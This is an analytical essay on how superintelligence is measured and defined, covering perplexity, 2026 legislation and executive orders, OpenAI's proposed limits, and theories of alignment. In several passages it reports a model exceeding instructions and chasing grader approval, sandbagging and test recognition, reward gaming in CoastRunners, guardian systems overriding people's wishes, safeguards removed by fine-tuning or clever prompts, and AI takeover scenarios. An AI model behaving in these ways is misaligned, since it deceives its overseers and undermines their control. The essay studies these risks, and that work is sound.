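On the same assumption, the typical probability (a geometric average) that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. That modest improvement accompanied a large change in what the models could do. But the last row shows the main difficulty with using perplexity to recognise superintelligence. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in that range but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also says nobody could have been sure in advance that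 the earlier abilities would appear where they did. Somebody who learned that a new model had reached 0.69 would have good reason to expect it to be more capable than the last one, but couldn't tell from that figure whether it could beat every human at, say, economic forecasting.

Pachocki discusses other problems with perplexity. Companies use different test sets and different mixtures of training data, so their perplexity scores are difficult to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also doesn't measure progress made after the prediction stage, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity.

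Finally, nobody knows how low the score can go. Programmers make some choices that no reader could foresee, so perfect prediction is impossible. A model that went from 0.70 to 0.65 would have removed half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only an eighth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to produce larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an article in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz supports publishing the figures but argues that they miss "at least half the picture". GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, despite being almost three years apart. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. This is strong evidence against using perplexity alone, since a tester who did so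 would have missed most of what changed between 2023 and late 2025. He also questions whether lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, because everything about the models was improving at the same time. He reports a concern from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, which Mowshowitz doubts but thinks possible.

Companies' models are hard to compare partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Two models might predict a 12-letter word equally well, each with a total loss of 6 bits. If one reads the word as two tokens and the other as three, they average 3 and 2 bits per token, which gives perplexities of 8 and 4. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested dividing by the number of bytes instead, which would give both models half a bit per letter. Microsoft avoided the problem for its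 model MAI-2 Base by using OpenAI's tokens and test set. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Suleyman says is close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. People write many false things, and a good predictor of their text will predict the falsehoods too.

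### Whether perplexity has a human reference point

Text prediction could still be a useful measure here if one knew how well people do it. In 2007 people seemed to predict English better than the best programs, according to figures that Legg and Hutter cited. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people were far behind language models.

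In the first experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, sixty people played a game in which they guessed each next token in passages from the internet, seeing the correct answer before they guessed again. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by today's standards, was more accurate than every player. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still got only 26% to 32% right. Part of the gap may come from the odd pieces that models divide text into, because the gap shrank considerably when the researchers looked only at whole-word tokens.

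Measuring human perplexity was harder, since nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens. In a second game, 54 people saw a passage with two possible continuations, one real and one from a small version of GPT-2, and said how likely each was to be real. Shlegeris and colleagues used the ratios to estimate the probabilities people would have given to the correct tokens. The estimate is rough because it uses only 120 passages and assumes that everybody has the same expectations and plays optimally, which the researchers call questionable. But people again did worse than fairly small models such as GPT-2-large.

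Perplexity probably does have a human reference point, at least for ordinary English, but models such as GPT-2-large passed it years ago, while they were still much worse than people at most other things. Passing people at prediction is therefore not enough to make a model a superintelligence. No one has published a human score for predicting OpenAI's code, and the company's engineers might do considerably better at that than strangers do at predicting text from web pages.

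A model can predict text better than people without predicting it the way they do. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) compares models' predictions with data on how people read. As models become more accurate, their probabilities at first fit the human data more closely, but after a certain point the fit gets worse. The paper suggests that models may draw on far larger short-term and long-term memories than readers have. At the levels in OpenAI's table, then, a lower score no longer indicates that a model is becoming more like people, and it shows how far ahead the model is only at prediction.

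### The strongest systems of late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it beat the earlier GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and by 9 percentage points on a test of scientific work at a computer. On a set of legal assignments, it more than doubled the pass rate of Claude Fable 5.2, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. These are large improvements over other AI models, but they don't show how the system compares with people. A system can double its competitor's pass rate and still be worse than a good solicitor. The open mathematical problems are a better test of Brown's claim.

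In another article, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes a very uneven system. He writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. It often goes beyond its instructions, and it seems to aim at whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user had in mind. He reports that most people reacted negatively. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making the models pleasant to work with.

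This is a critic's impression, not a controlled test, and nobody has shown that Astra is worse than the best humans at understanding requests. But if Mowshowitz is roughly right, a competent human assistant would beat it at an ordinary and important cognitive task. Like Lopsided, the hypothetical system that was better than everyone at proofs and persuasion but worse than everyone at planning, Astra would then fail any definition that requires a system to outperform people in every domain. Someone who defends a looser wording, such as "virtually all", could reply that misreading requests is only one weakness. That seems too generous, because almost every task that people give to a machine begins with a request.

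The unevenness may arise because developers can automatically reward a model for correct proofs and working programs, while it is much harder to check automatically whether the model understood what a client meant. If so, abilities that are hard to score will tend to improve last, and it will also be hardest to show by testing that a system has passed everyone at them.

A poor result doesn't prove that a system lacks an ability, either. Superintelligence is defined by what a system can do when it tries, and a tester who sees only its behaviour may not know whether it tried. Astra may understand what a user wants and still pursue a high grade instead. Mowshowitz also warns of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, and Pachocki expects future models to become better at recognising tests.

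It will therefore always be easier to disprove the claim that a system has passed every human than to prove it. One task at which the best person reliably wins is enough to disprove it, provided that the system was performing as well as it could. However many tasks the system has won, a person might still beat it at one that hasn't been tested. The best available evidence would be a long, well-funded search for such tasks that offered prizes to anyone who could still beat the system and found none.

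## How bills, orders and companies define superintelligence

A law about superintelligence needs a definition that courts and agencies can apply, but nobody has a good test for superintelligence. If the law covers only systems that outperform every human at everything, a regulator might be unable to prove a violation until long after the system exists, while a law that covers much weaker systems may ban products already on sale. *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (Aspen Digital, 2026), a handbook for people who draft and interpret legislation, treats legal definitions of AI as choices that affect a law's scope and enforcement, with no single correct answer.

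### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, sets a high bar for what counts as superintelligence. An introductory paragraph defines it as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

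The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, launched the Statement on 22 October 2025 and counted more than 15,000 signatures that day. The Statement's website later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the first signatories, along with five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

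The definition compares a system with every individual and requires a significant lead, but it doesn't mention groups of people or the resources each side gets. The high threshold probably helped attract such a varied group of signatories, since someone can sign and still welcome better medical software. Short summaries omit some of this detail. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", without specifying which humans or which tasks.

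Because the prohibition would cover development, somebody would have to judge whether an unfinished system will be a superintelligence, which is harder than testing a finished one. OpenAI's chief scientist says he doesn't know what abilities his company's next models will have. The conditions for lifting the prohibition are also vague, since the Statement doesn't specify how many scientists, or which ones, make a consensus. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quotes a signatory who calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is fair if scientists can expect to meet the first condition, but otherwise the prohibition would work as a permanent ban.

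### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and their definition of it changed within three weeks.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that people could easily modify to reach that level. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, Sanders' office instead referred on the same day to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

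The sponsors' 23 September press release, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Accounts of the introduced bills follow this later wording. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill, H.R. 10538, defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can destroy or disempower humanity.

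The three hypothetical systems from the worked example show how much the wording of a definition matters. Steady beat the average person on each test but not the best person. Champion narrowly beat the best person on each test. Lopsided beat everyone at proofs and persuasion but nobody at planning.

| Definition | Steady | Champion | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | Only if two or three points is a significant lead | No |
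| Early summary of the bill | Yes against an average person, no against the best | Yes | Yes, if two tasks out of three are a "broad range" |
| Later wording of the bill | Yes against an average person, no against the best | Yes | Yes, since two tasks out of three are "most" |

The later wording is narrower in two ways. A system no longer counts if it only equals people, and it must be better than them in more than half of all domains. If there were a hundred domains, a system that was better than people at thirty, including law, medicine and programming, could well cover a broad range but not most of the hundred.

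Neither edit settles the larger ambiguity of whose performance counts as "human". Under both versions, whether Steady is legal depends on whether it is compared with an average person or the best one, and the same is probably true of real systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. AGI is usually defined as a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, which fits the early summary almost exactly. If the comparison is with a typical adult, that summary would probably have banned Astra and its closest rivals, and perhaps some older models.

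The later wording gives a less certain result. Astra is better than a typical adult at programming, mathematics and translation, but whether those count as most domains depends on how a court divides up the domains. If the comparison is with the best people, no existing system seems to qualify. Noam Brown of OpenAI claimed only that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in "some" domains. Stockfish, which plays only chess, would be legal under any of these readings.

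Given the penalties, engineers would want to know before starting work whether the bill's ambiguous definition compares their model with an average adult or with a Fields medallist. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

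The bill also includes a temporary pause on advanced AI, with a boundary that is much easier to measure than the permanent ban's. The Standard reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the department's secretary would adjust every year. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations per second would reach it in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins. But that number is only a rough guide to ability, because better methods can produce an equally capable system with less computing.

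Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also aims to catch dangerous systems early by banning those with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. These capacities are easier to test for than superiority across most domains. But without further limits, the ban could cover systems well below superintelligence. For example, a poker program that bluffs has some capacity to deceive humans.

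### Danger as part of the definition

In the later wording, the second half of the bill's definition covers any system with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government. This half doesn't compare the system with people, and a system that meets either half counts as a superintelligence.

A system could therefore be a superintelligence in law without being one in the usual sense. For example, a program might be able to design a pathogen deadly enough to end civilisation and get a laboratory to make it, but be unable to write a decent letter or plan a holiday. It would fail the first half of the definition but meet the second. If the aim is to prevent catastrophe, it is an advantage that the definition covers such a program, because its other weaknesses wouldn't make it less deadly.

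But it also changes what people can prove by using the word. Whether a system that outperforms everyone could disempower humanity is an open empirical question. The second half of the definition makes "this superintelligence could disempower humanity" true automatically. Someone who defends the ban by saying that superintelligence is dangerous should specify which half she means, or she may appear to have proved something about very capable systems in general.

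The second half still concerns only what a system could do, so a perfectly obedient system would qualify if its owner could use it to seize power. That seems intentional, since Casar worries about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

The department would have to use smaller tests and simulations to infer whether a system could overthrow a government, because it couldn't safely let the system try. The answer also depends on the system's surroundings, since the same model might be harmless on an isolated computer but dangerous once a country had connected it to its power grid, banks and weapons. The early summary set an even lower bar because it included "undermining" the U.S. government, which could cover a successful disinformation campaign. The later wording drops "undermining".

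Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who endorse a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the problem seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Both bills are still in committee. They were unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants her party to make the ban a priority from the first day. President Trump could still veto it.

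Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes a similar proposal in Britain, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law.

### Executive Order 14434

While Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence, Trump has ordered the federal government to call all AI superintelligence. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their communications, reports and policy documents.

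The order renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), for now keeps the definition in an existing statute, 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Spam filters and programs that recommend films therefore count as "Super Intelligence", as would Steady, Champion, Lopsided and Stockfish.

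The two meanings have already caused confusion. Trump told the UN that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar replied that experts fear superintelligence could kill countless people, yet the president wants to encourage it. Casar was using the technical meaning, while Trump was probably talking about AI in general. Common Dreams thought Trump's remarks made it apparent that he didn't know the word had a specific meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls the change an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing technical term.

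The order has little immediate legal effect. Arnold & Porter point out that it places no obligations on private parties and sets no penalties. But Trump has posted that the White House regards anyone who keeps using the old term as "THE ENEMY". On 28 November he claimed that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he did not explain who would have to use it.

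A new legal definition could matter more. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president a proposed federal definition of "Super Intelligence" and to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. The White House does not appear to have published a proposal by the end of November, and the order doesn't specify whether it will. Only Congress can change the statutory definition. If it did, laws that rely on the current definition could cover different products, according to Arnold & Porter. For example, laws that now apply to spam filters could stop covering them if the new definition were limited to systems that outperform people.

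### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman proposed limiting superintelligence instead of banning it. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, suggests two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with a limit that can rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

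Altman and Brockman's defense of the first principle goes beyond the usual warning about misaligned goals. They write that even if developers built a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They don't develop the argument, but alignment and control are different. A four-year-old's devoted parents want what is good for her, but she doesn't decide where the family lives, and she couldn't judge their reasons if they explained them.

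Even if a perfectly aligned system left decisions to people because they wanted that, they would keep control only as long as the system continued to defer to them, and they might have to trust its account of what each option would lead to. I. J. Good hoped for a machine docile enough to tell people how to control it, but if Altman and Brockman are right, people might not understand what it told them.

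If the phrase "relative to people" includes people who use AI, each new model could raise the limit on the next one. Genewein and colleagues avoided this difficulty by restricting their human experts to the technology of 2010. Altman and Brockman let the standard change without specifying which tools count.

Altman and Brockman also favour basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. But perplexity can't measure how far ahead of people a model is in general. For the first threshold, they would look mainly at monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Monitorability seems more practical than perplexity, and it is closer to what they are worried about.

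Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman partly conceded this in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, where he called the proposal "a high-level idea" and wrote that the details would matter a lot.

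The proposal has no enforcer, which is a problem by its own standards. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's pause in training in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A voluntary limit with no inspector would leave them in the same position. On the same day, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for legislation to require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI. Such a law could provide an inspector, but legislators would still have to decide how far AI may exceed human abilities.

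## What it would mean for its interests to match humanity's

Altman and Brockman write about a "perfectly aligned" AI, a phrase that could describe very different machines. One might carry out whatever its owner ordered, another might give people what they want at the moment, and a third might do what was best for them even if they begged it to stop. "Interests" is ambiguous too, because a person's interests can be her goals or what is good for her.

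### Aims and welfare

"Interests" can mean aims or welfare, and the two can conflict. A smoker who crosses town to buy cigarettes pursues her aims but harms her welfare. Aims and welfare can also exist separately. A chess program aims at checkmate, but nothing is good or bad for the program. A newborn baby has hardly any aims, but many things are good or bad for her.

Warnings about superintelligence mostly concern its aims, which it could pursue without being conscious or hating people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. The engineer has nothing against ants, but his aims are very bad for their welfare. People would be in a similar position if a superintelligence's aims were bad for them, even if the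 system had no welfare of its own.

### How a system's aims could relate to people's

A system shares a person's goal if the same outcome would satisfy both. Two goals can be worded the same way and still conflict. If two sisters each want to be the sole owner of their late mother's house, only one can get what she wants. Likewise, a machine that copied human ambition exactly and wanted wealth and influence for itself would compete with people for them.

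Goals can also be different but compatible. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems might never trouble a nearby farming village. But compatibility depends on circumstances as well as goals, since the system might one day need the village's river to cool its computers. Stephen Hawking gave the similar example of an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods their anthill for a hydroelectric project. People disagree about how often a superintelligence would compete with humans for resources.

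A system's goals might depend on people doing well. This is much more reassuring if human welfare is one of its final goals than if it is only a means to them. A system that needed people only to run its power stations would have a reason to protect them until robots could do the work. If human welfare were also one of its final goals, it would still have a reason to protect them after that.

Finally, goals can be opposed, so that one side succeeds only if the other fails, as in chess. A military system built to defeat a particular country would have such a goal. But a system could do just as much harm without an opposed goal, as Hawking's example shows.

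A match can also be temporary. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls alignment static if a system's goals match people's current goals, and dynamic if they continue to match as people's goals change. The difference is large over a century or two. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and expects that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A machine that had adopted the goals of Americans in 1800 and never updated them would be badly misaligned with their descendants.

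### Whose interests count as humanity's

Humanity does not have a single set of goals, and it isn't always possible to construct one by majority vote. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi have to decide what a powerful AI system should work on first. From most to least preferred, their rankings are:

- Ana: disease, poverty, space travel
- Ben: poverty, space travel, disease
- Chi: space travel, disease, poverty

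Ana and Chi would rather the system start with disease than poverty, Ana and Ben prefer poverty to space travel, and Ben and Chi prefer space travel to disease. Whichever the system starts with, two of the three would have preferred the same alternative. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, any method of combining people's rankings into one consistent ranking must violate at least one condition that seems very mild.

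Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair ways to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found the true theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else by argument, so building it into machines would mean imposing it on them.

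Gabriel considers three approaches. The first is to start from human rights, which already have support in many traditions. People widely accept rights against violence and interference, but these don't tell a system which goals to prioritize. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. The second approach is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want safety, would probably want opportunities for human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off. The third is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting, which faces the problem posed by Arrow's impossibility theorem.

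Agreement on ethical principles can be superficial. Gabriel describes a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found agreement on five principles, including justice and privacy, but wide disagreement about what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies wrote more of the documents than any other group, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. People also disagree about whether "humanity's interests" should include those of people not yet born, and whether animals' interests should count too.

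Much alignment research does not address these questions. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that this research has tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator. Governments may welcome that focus. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests instead of humanity's.

Disagreements about values matter less for avoiding the worst outcomes than for choosing the best ones. Gabriel distinguishes the minimalist goal of tying AI to some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the maximalist goal of finding the best values. People who disagree about taxes, religion and space travel nearly all want humanity to survive, so we can call a system that would exterminate everyone misaligned with humanity without settling their other disagreements.

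### Obedience, preferences, welfare and better-informed wishes

Even a system that serves only one person needs a standard for what serving her means. The simplest is to follow her instructions, but Gabriel warns about systems that follow them too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that. Similarly, a system trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following her intentions instead would fix many such cases, but she might still intend something foolish or cruel.

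A system could infer a person's present preferences from her behaviour, but this is hard because many different preferences can explain the same choice. A woman who buys a salad may like salad, or be on a diet, or want to avoid the queue for burgers. People also choose things that harm them, as addicts do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that somebody can click on a link without benefiting from it or showing what she values.

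Aligning AI with a person's welfare avoids that problem, since the system would do what is good for her whether or not she chose it. Gabriel thinks most people accept some core elements of well-being, such as health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. But welfare can conflict with what is right. Stealing might be good for her, and punishing an innocent person might prevent a riot. Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI with moral principles that can also take account of rights and fairness.

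The last option is to do what people would want if they were better informed. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to everybody. A system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and then act on the wishes they would share. The quoted condition covers cases such as Fred, who plans to murder Steve. Fred thinks he wants to protect others from Steve, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan,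 so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, not only on how many people share them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could counter a weak, confused wish held by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. He also saw the procedure as a starting point that could be replaced based on people's extrapolated wishes.

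Nobody knows how to do this extrapolation, and the result might depend on the method. Fred might come to want one thing if he studied philosophy before economics, and another if he studied economics first. Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers' choice of method could make a huge difference. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves the proposal for an extremely advanced AGI whose developers are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated targets. The proposal is therefore better understood as an ideal than as a plan for the first superintelligence.

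### Three test cases

If alignment means following an operator's instructions, a system that always obeys one ruler is perfectly aligned, however badly the ruler treats everyone else. Aligning it with his preferences or welfare instead wouldn't necessarily help his subjects. Neither would aligning it with what he would want if he were better informed, since knowing more might make him a more effective tyrant. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal.

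A standard that rules out this system must also count the subjects. Yudkowsky counts everyone. He considers the objection that "Dennis" might think it fair for Dennis to own the world, and asks his critics what general policy they would recommend if they couldn't put their own names in it. Hardly anyone would recommend giving the world to whoever claims it. This argument probably wouldn't persuade Dennis, but a procedure can be fair without his approval.

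Suppose a guardian keeps people safe against their will, like the robots in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, which protect people from all pain and danger with no regard for their liberty. If somebody tells the guardian to stop and it continues, it violates its instructions. It also acts against people's present preferences, but those could change. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who grow up with little opportunity may become reconciled to it. After two generations of guardianship, most people might prefer it, and a system that considered only preferences would detect no problem.

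Whether the guardian serves people's welfare depends on whether welfare includes autonomy. If welfare means only safety and freedom from pain, the guardian serves it very well. It is less certain whether the guardian does what people would want if they knew more. Most would probably still object to it, but they might not, and the guardian could claim to know this better than they did. Yudkowsky saw this danger. He thought one person should not claim to act on another's volition beyond what she would readily agree to, and he wouldn't trust a politician who claimed to follow someone's volition while that person protested. He thought different precautions would apply to a superintelligence, but people would still have great difficulty checking its claims about what they would want.

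The third system is much less worrying. It comes from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) and places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned by all four standards, because people didn't ask for the extra tea, don't want it, don't need it, and wouldn't want it if they knew more. But the only result could be a few too many recommendations of green tea. Misalignment comes in degrees, and a small mismatch is little cause for alarm.

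Thorstad argues that misalignment would have to be much more severe to lead to catastrophe. A system might care far too little about people losing control of their future, which he calls "catastrophic underweighting". Or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss, which he calls "rapid swamping". He argues that evidence of some misalignment doesn't establish misalignment this severe.

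How a system adds up values can matter as much as the size of the original mistake. Suppose the green tea system values each extra cup at one unit and counts humanity's disempowerment as a loss of a trillion units. If the system took over and made eight billion people drink one extra cup a day, the tea would outweigh the loss after 125 days, as long as every cup kept its full value. If the system instead capped the total value of extra tea at a thousand units, no amount of tea could justify a takeover.

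### How alignment can make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making a powerful system more aligned can increase the risk of misuse. They write about AGI but define it as superior to people in virtually all cognitive capacities, so their argument also applies to superintelligence. They assume that such a system could dominate humanity. It might take control itself if its goals differ from its designers', but if its goals match those of a particular group, members of that group could use it to dominate everyone else.

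The group would have much more trouble doing this with a misaligned system, because a would-be dictator can't rely on a machine that keeps pursuing its own goals to carry out a complicated plan.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the trade-off follows from the meaning of "alignment". If a system were aligned with every being whose welfare matters morally, nobody would be left out. They also think partial alignment might prevent a takeover without making the system controllable enough for catastrophic misuse, though it might instead allow such misuse without preventing a takeover.

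Their main evidence comes from current techniques. Developers use ratings to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but someone with enough access can use the same kind of training to give a model harmful goals. A small amount of further training can also undo much of the developer's training. With representation engineering, developers can change a model's internal activity to make it more or less honest. People without such access often get around a model's safeguards with carefully written requests.

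Developers could try to build a system that refuses to help with misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a superhuman system with this goal would usually succeed. But customers may not want an assistant that resists them, and many safety researchers want people to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. Letting operators change the system's goals would also let a dictator who takes over the company change them, while preventing changes may make a mistake in the original goals permanent. This tradeoff seems to be the hardest part of the problem, and better training alone won't solve it.

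Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that they examine only a few techniques and that their argument is speculative. They suggest measures that could reduce the risks of both misuse and takeover, such as slowing races between developers and requiring independent risk assessments before release. They expect these measures to help more against misuse than against a sudden takeover, because misuse depends on who has access to a system and who monitors those users.

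### If the system has a welfare of its own

A superintelligence's own welfare could compete with people's even if its aims were perfectly good. Whether a machine could be conscious is unsettled, but if one were, its life could go well or badly, and people might owe it something. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the world with digital minds*, consider minds that would have "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence".

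Such a mind might be a super-beneficiary, a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than any person. *Super-beneficiaries*, an online reference entry, explains that digital hardware runs millions of times faster than biological neurons, so a digital mind might fit far more experience into a day. If the electricity that keeps one person comfortable for a year could run a thousand digital minds, each as happy as she is, someone who wanted to maximize total welfare would give the electricity to the digital minds.

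Rejecting this kind of utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that most reasonable moral views give some weight to how much a being would benefit from state aid or natural resources. Digital minds might therefore have the stronger claim to these, even if nobody violated a human right. There may still be reasons not to give them everything, such as the chance that the moral theory is wrong.

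*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two possibilities. A single digital mind might benefit more from a resource than any person would, or digital minds with ordinary needs might outnumber people. Governments could address the second problem by limiting how many digital minds anyone creates, but that wouldn't help if a single mind already had a stronger claim to resources than a whole city.

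Aligning a system's aims with people's wouldn't settle what people owed it. A system could be devoted to serving people and ask for nothing, yet still suffer while it worked. If developers instead aligned it with the welfare of every being that matters morally, including any conscious machines, it might conclude, without error or ill will, that people should have less.

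## Why a definition about ability leads to a worry about goals

The more an agent can achieve, the more its goals matter to others. A president's goals can matter to millions of people, while a house cat's make little difference even to the neighbours, because the cat can do little to pursue them. A definition of superintelligence that covers only ability therefore raises a question about goals that it doesn't answer.

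The usual argument that the answer could be bad for people has five premises:

1. A system better than every human at planning, science and persuasion could come to decide what happens in the world.
2. Its ability does not settle its goals.
3. Its goals may well not be ours.
4. Goals that are not ours would conflict with our interests.
5. People could not correct the system afterwards.

The conclusion is that superintelligence could lead to human extinction or disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future.

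In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung makes the bolder claim that AI will disempower humanity by 2100, not just that it could. He argues that it is practically possible to build AI capable of this by then, and that incentives and coordination problems will lead somebody to do it. Aligning such AI looks like a hard technical problem, and Dung expects misaligned systems to try to disempower humanity because doing so would help them achieve a wide range of goals.

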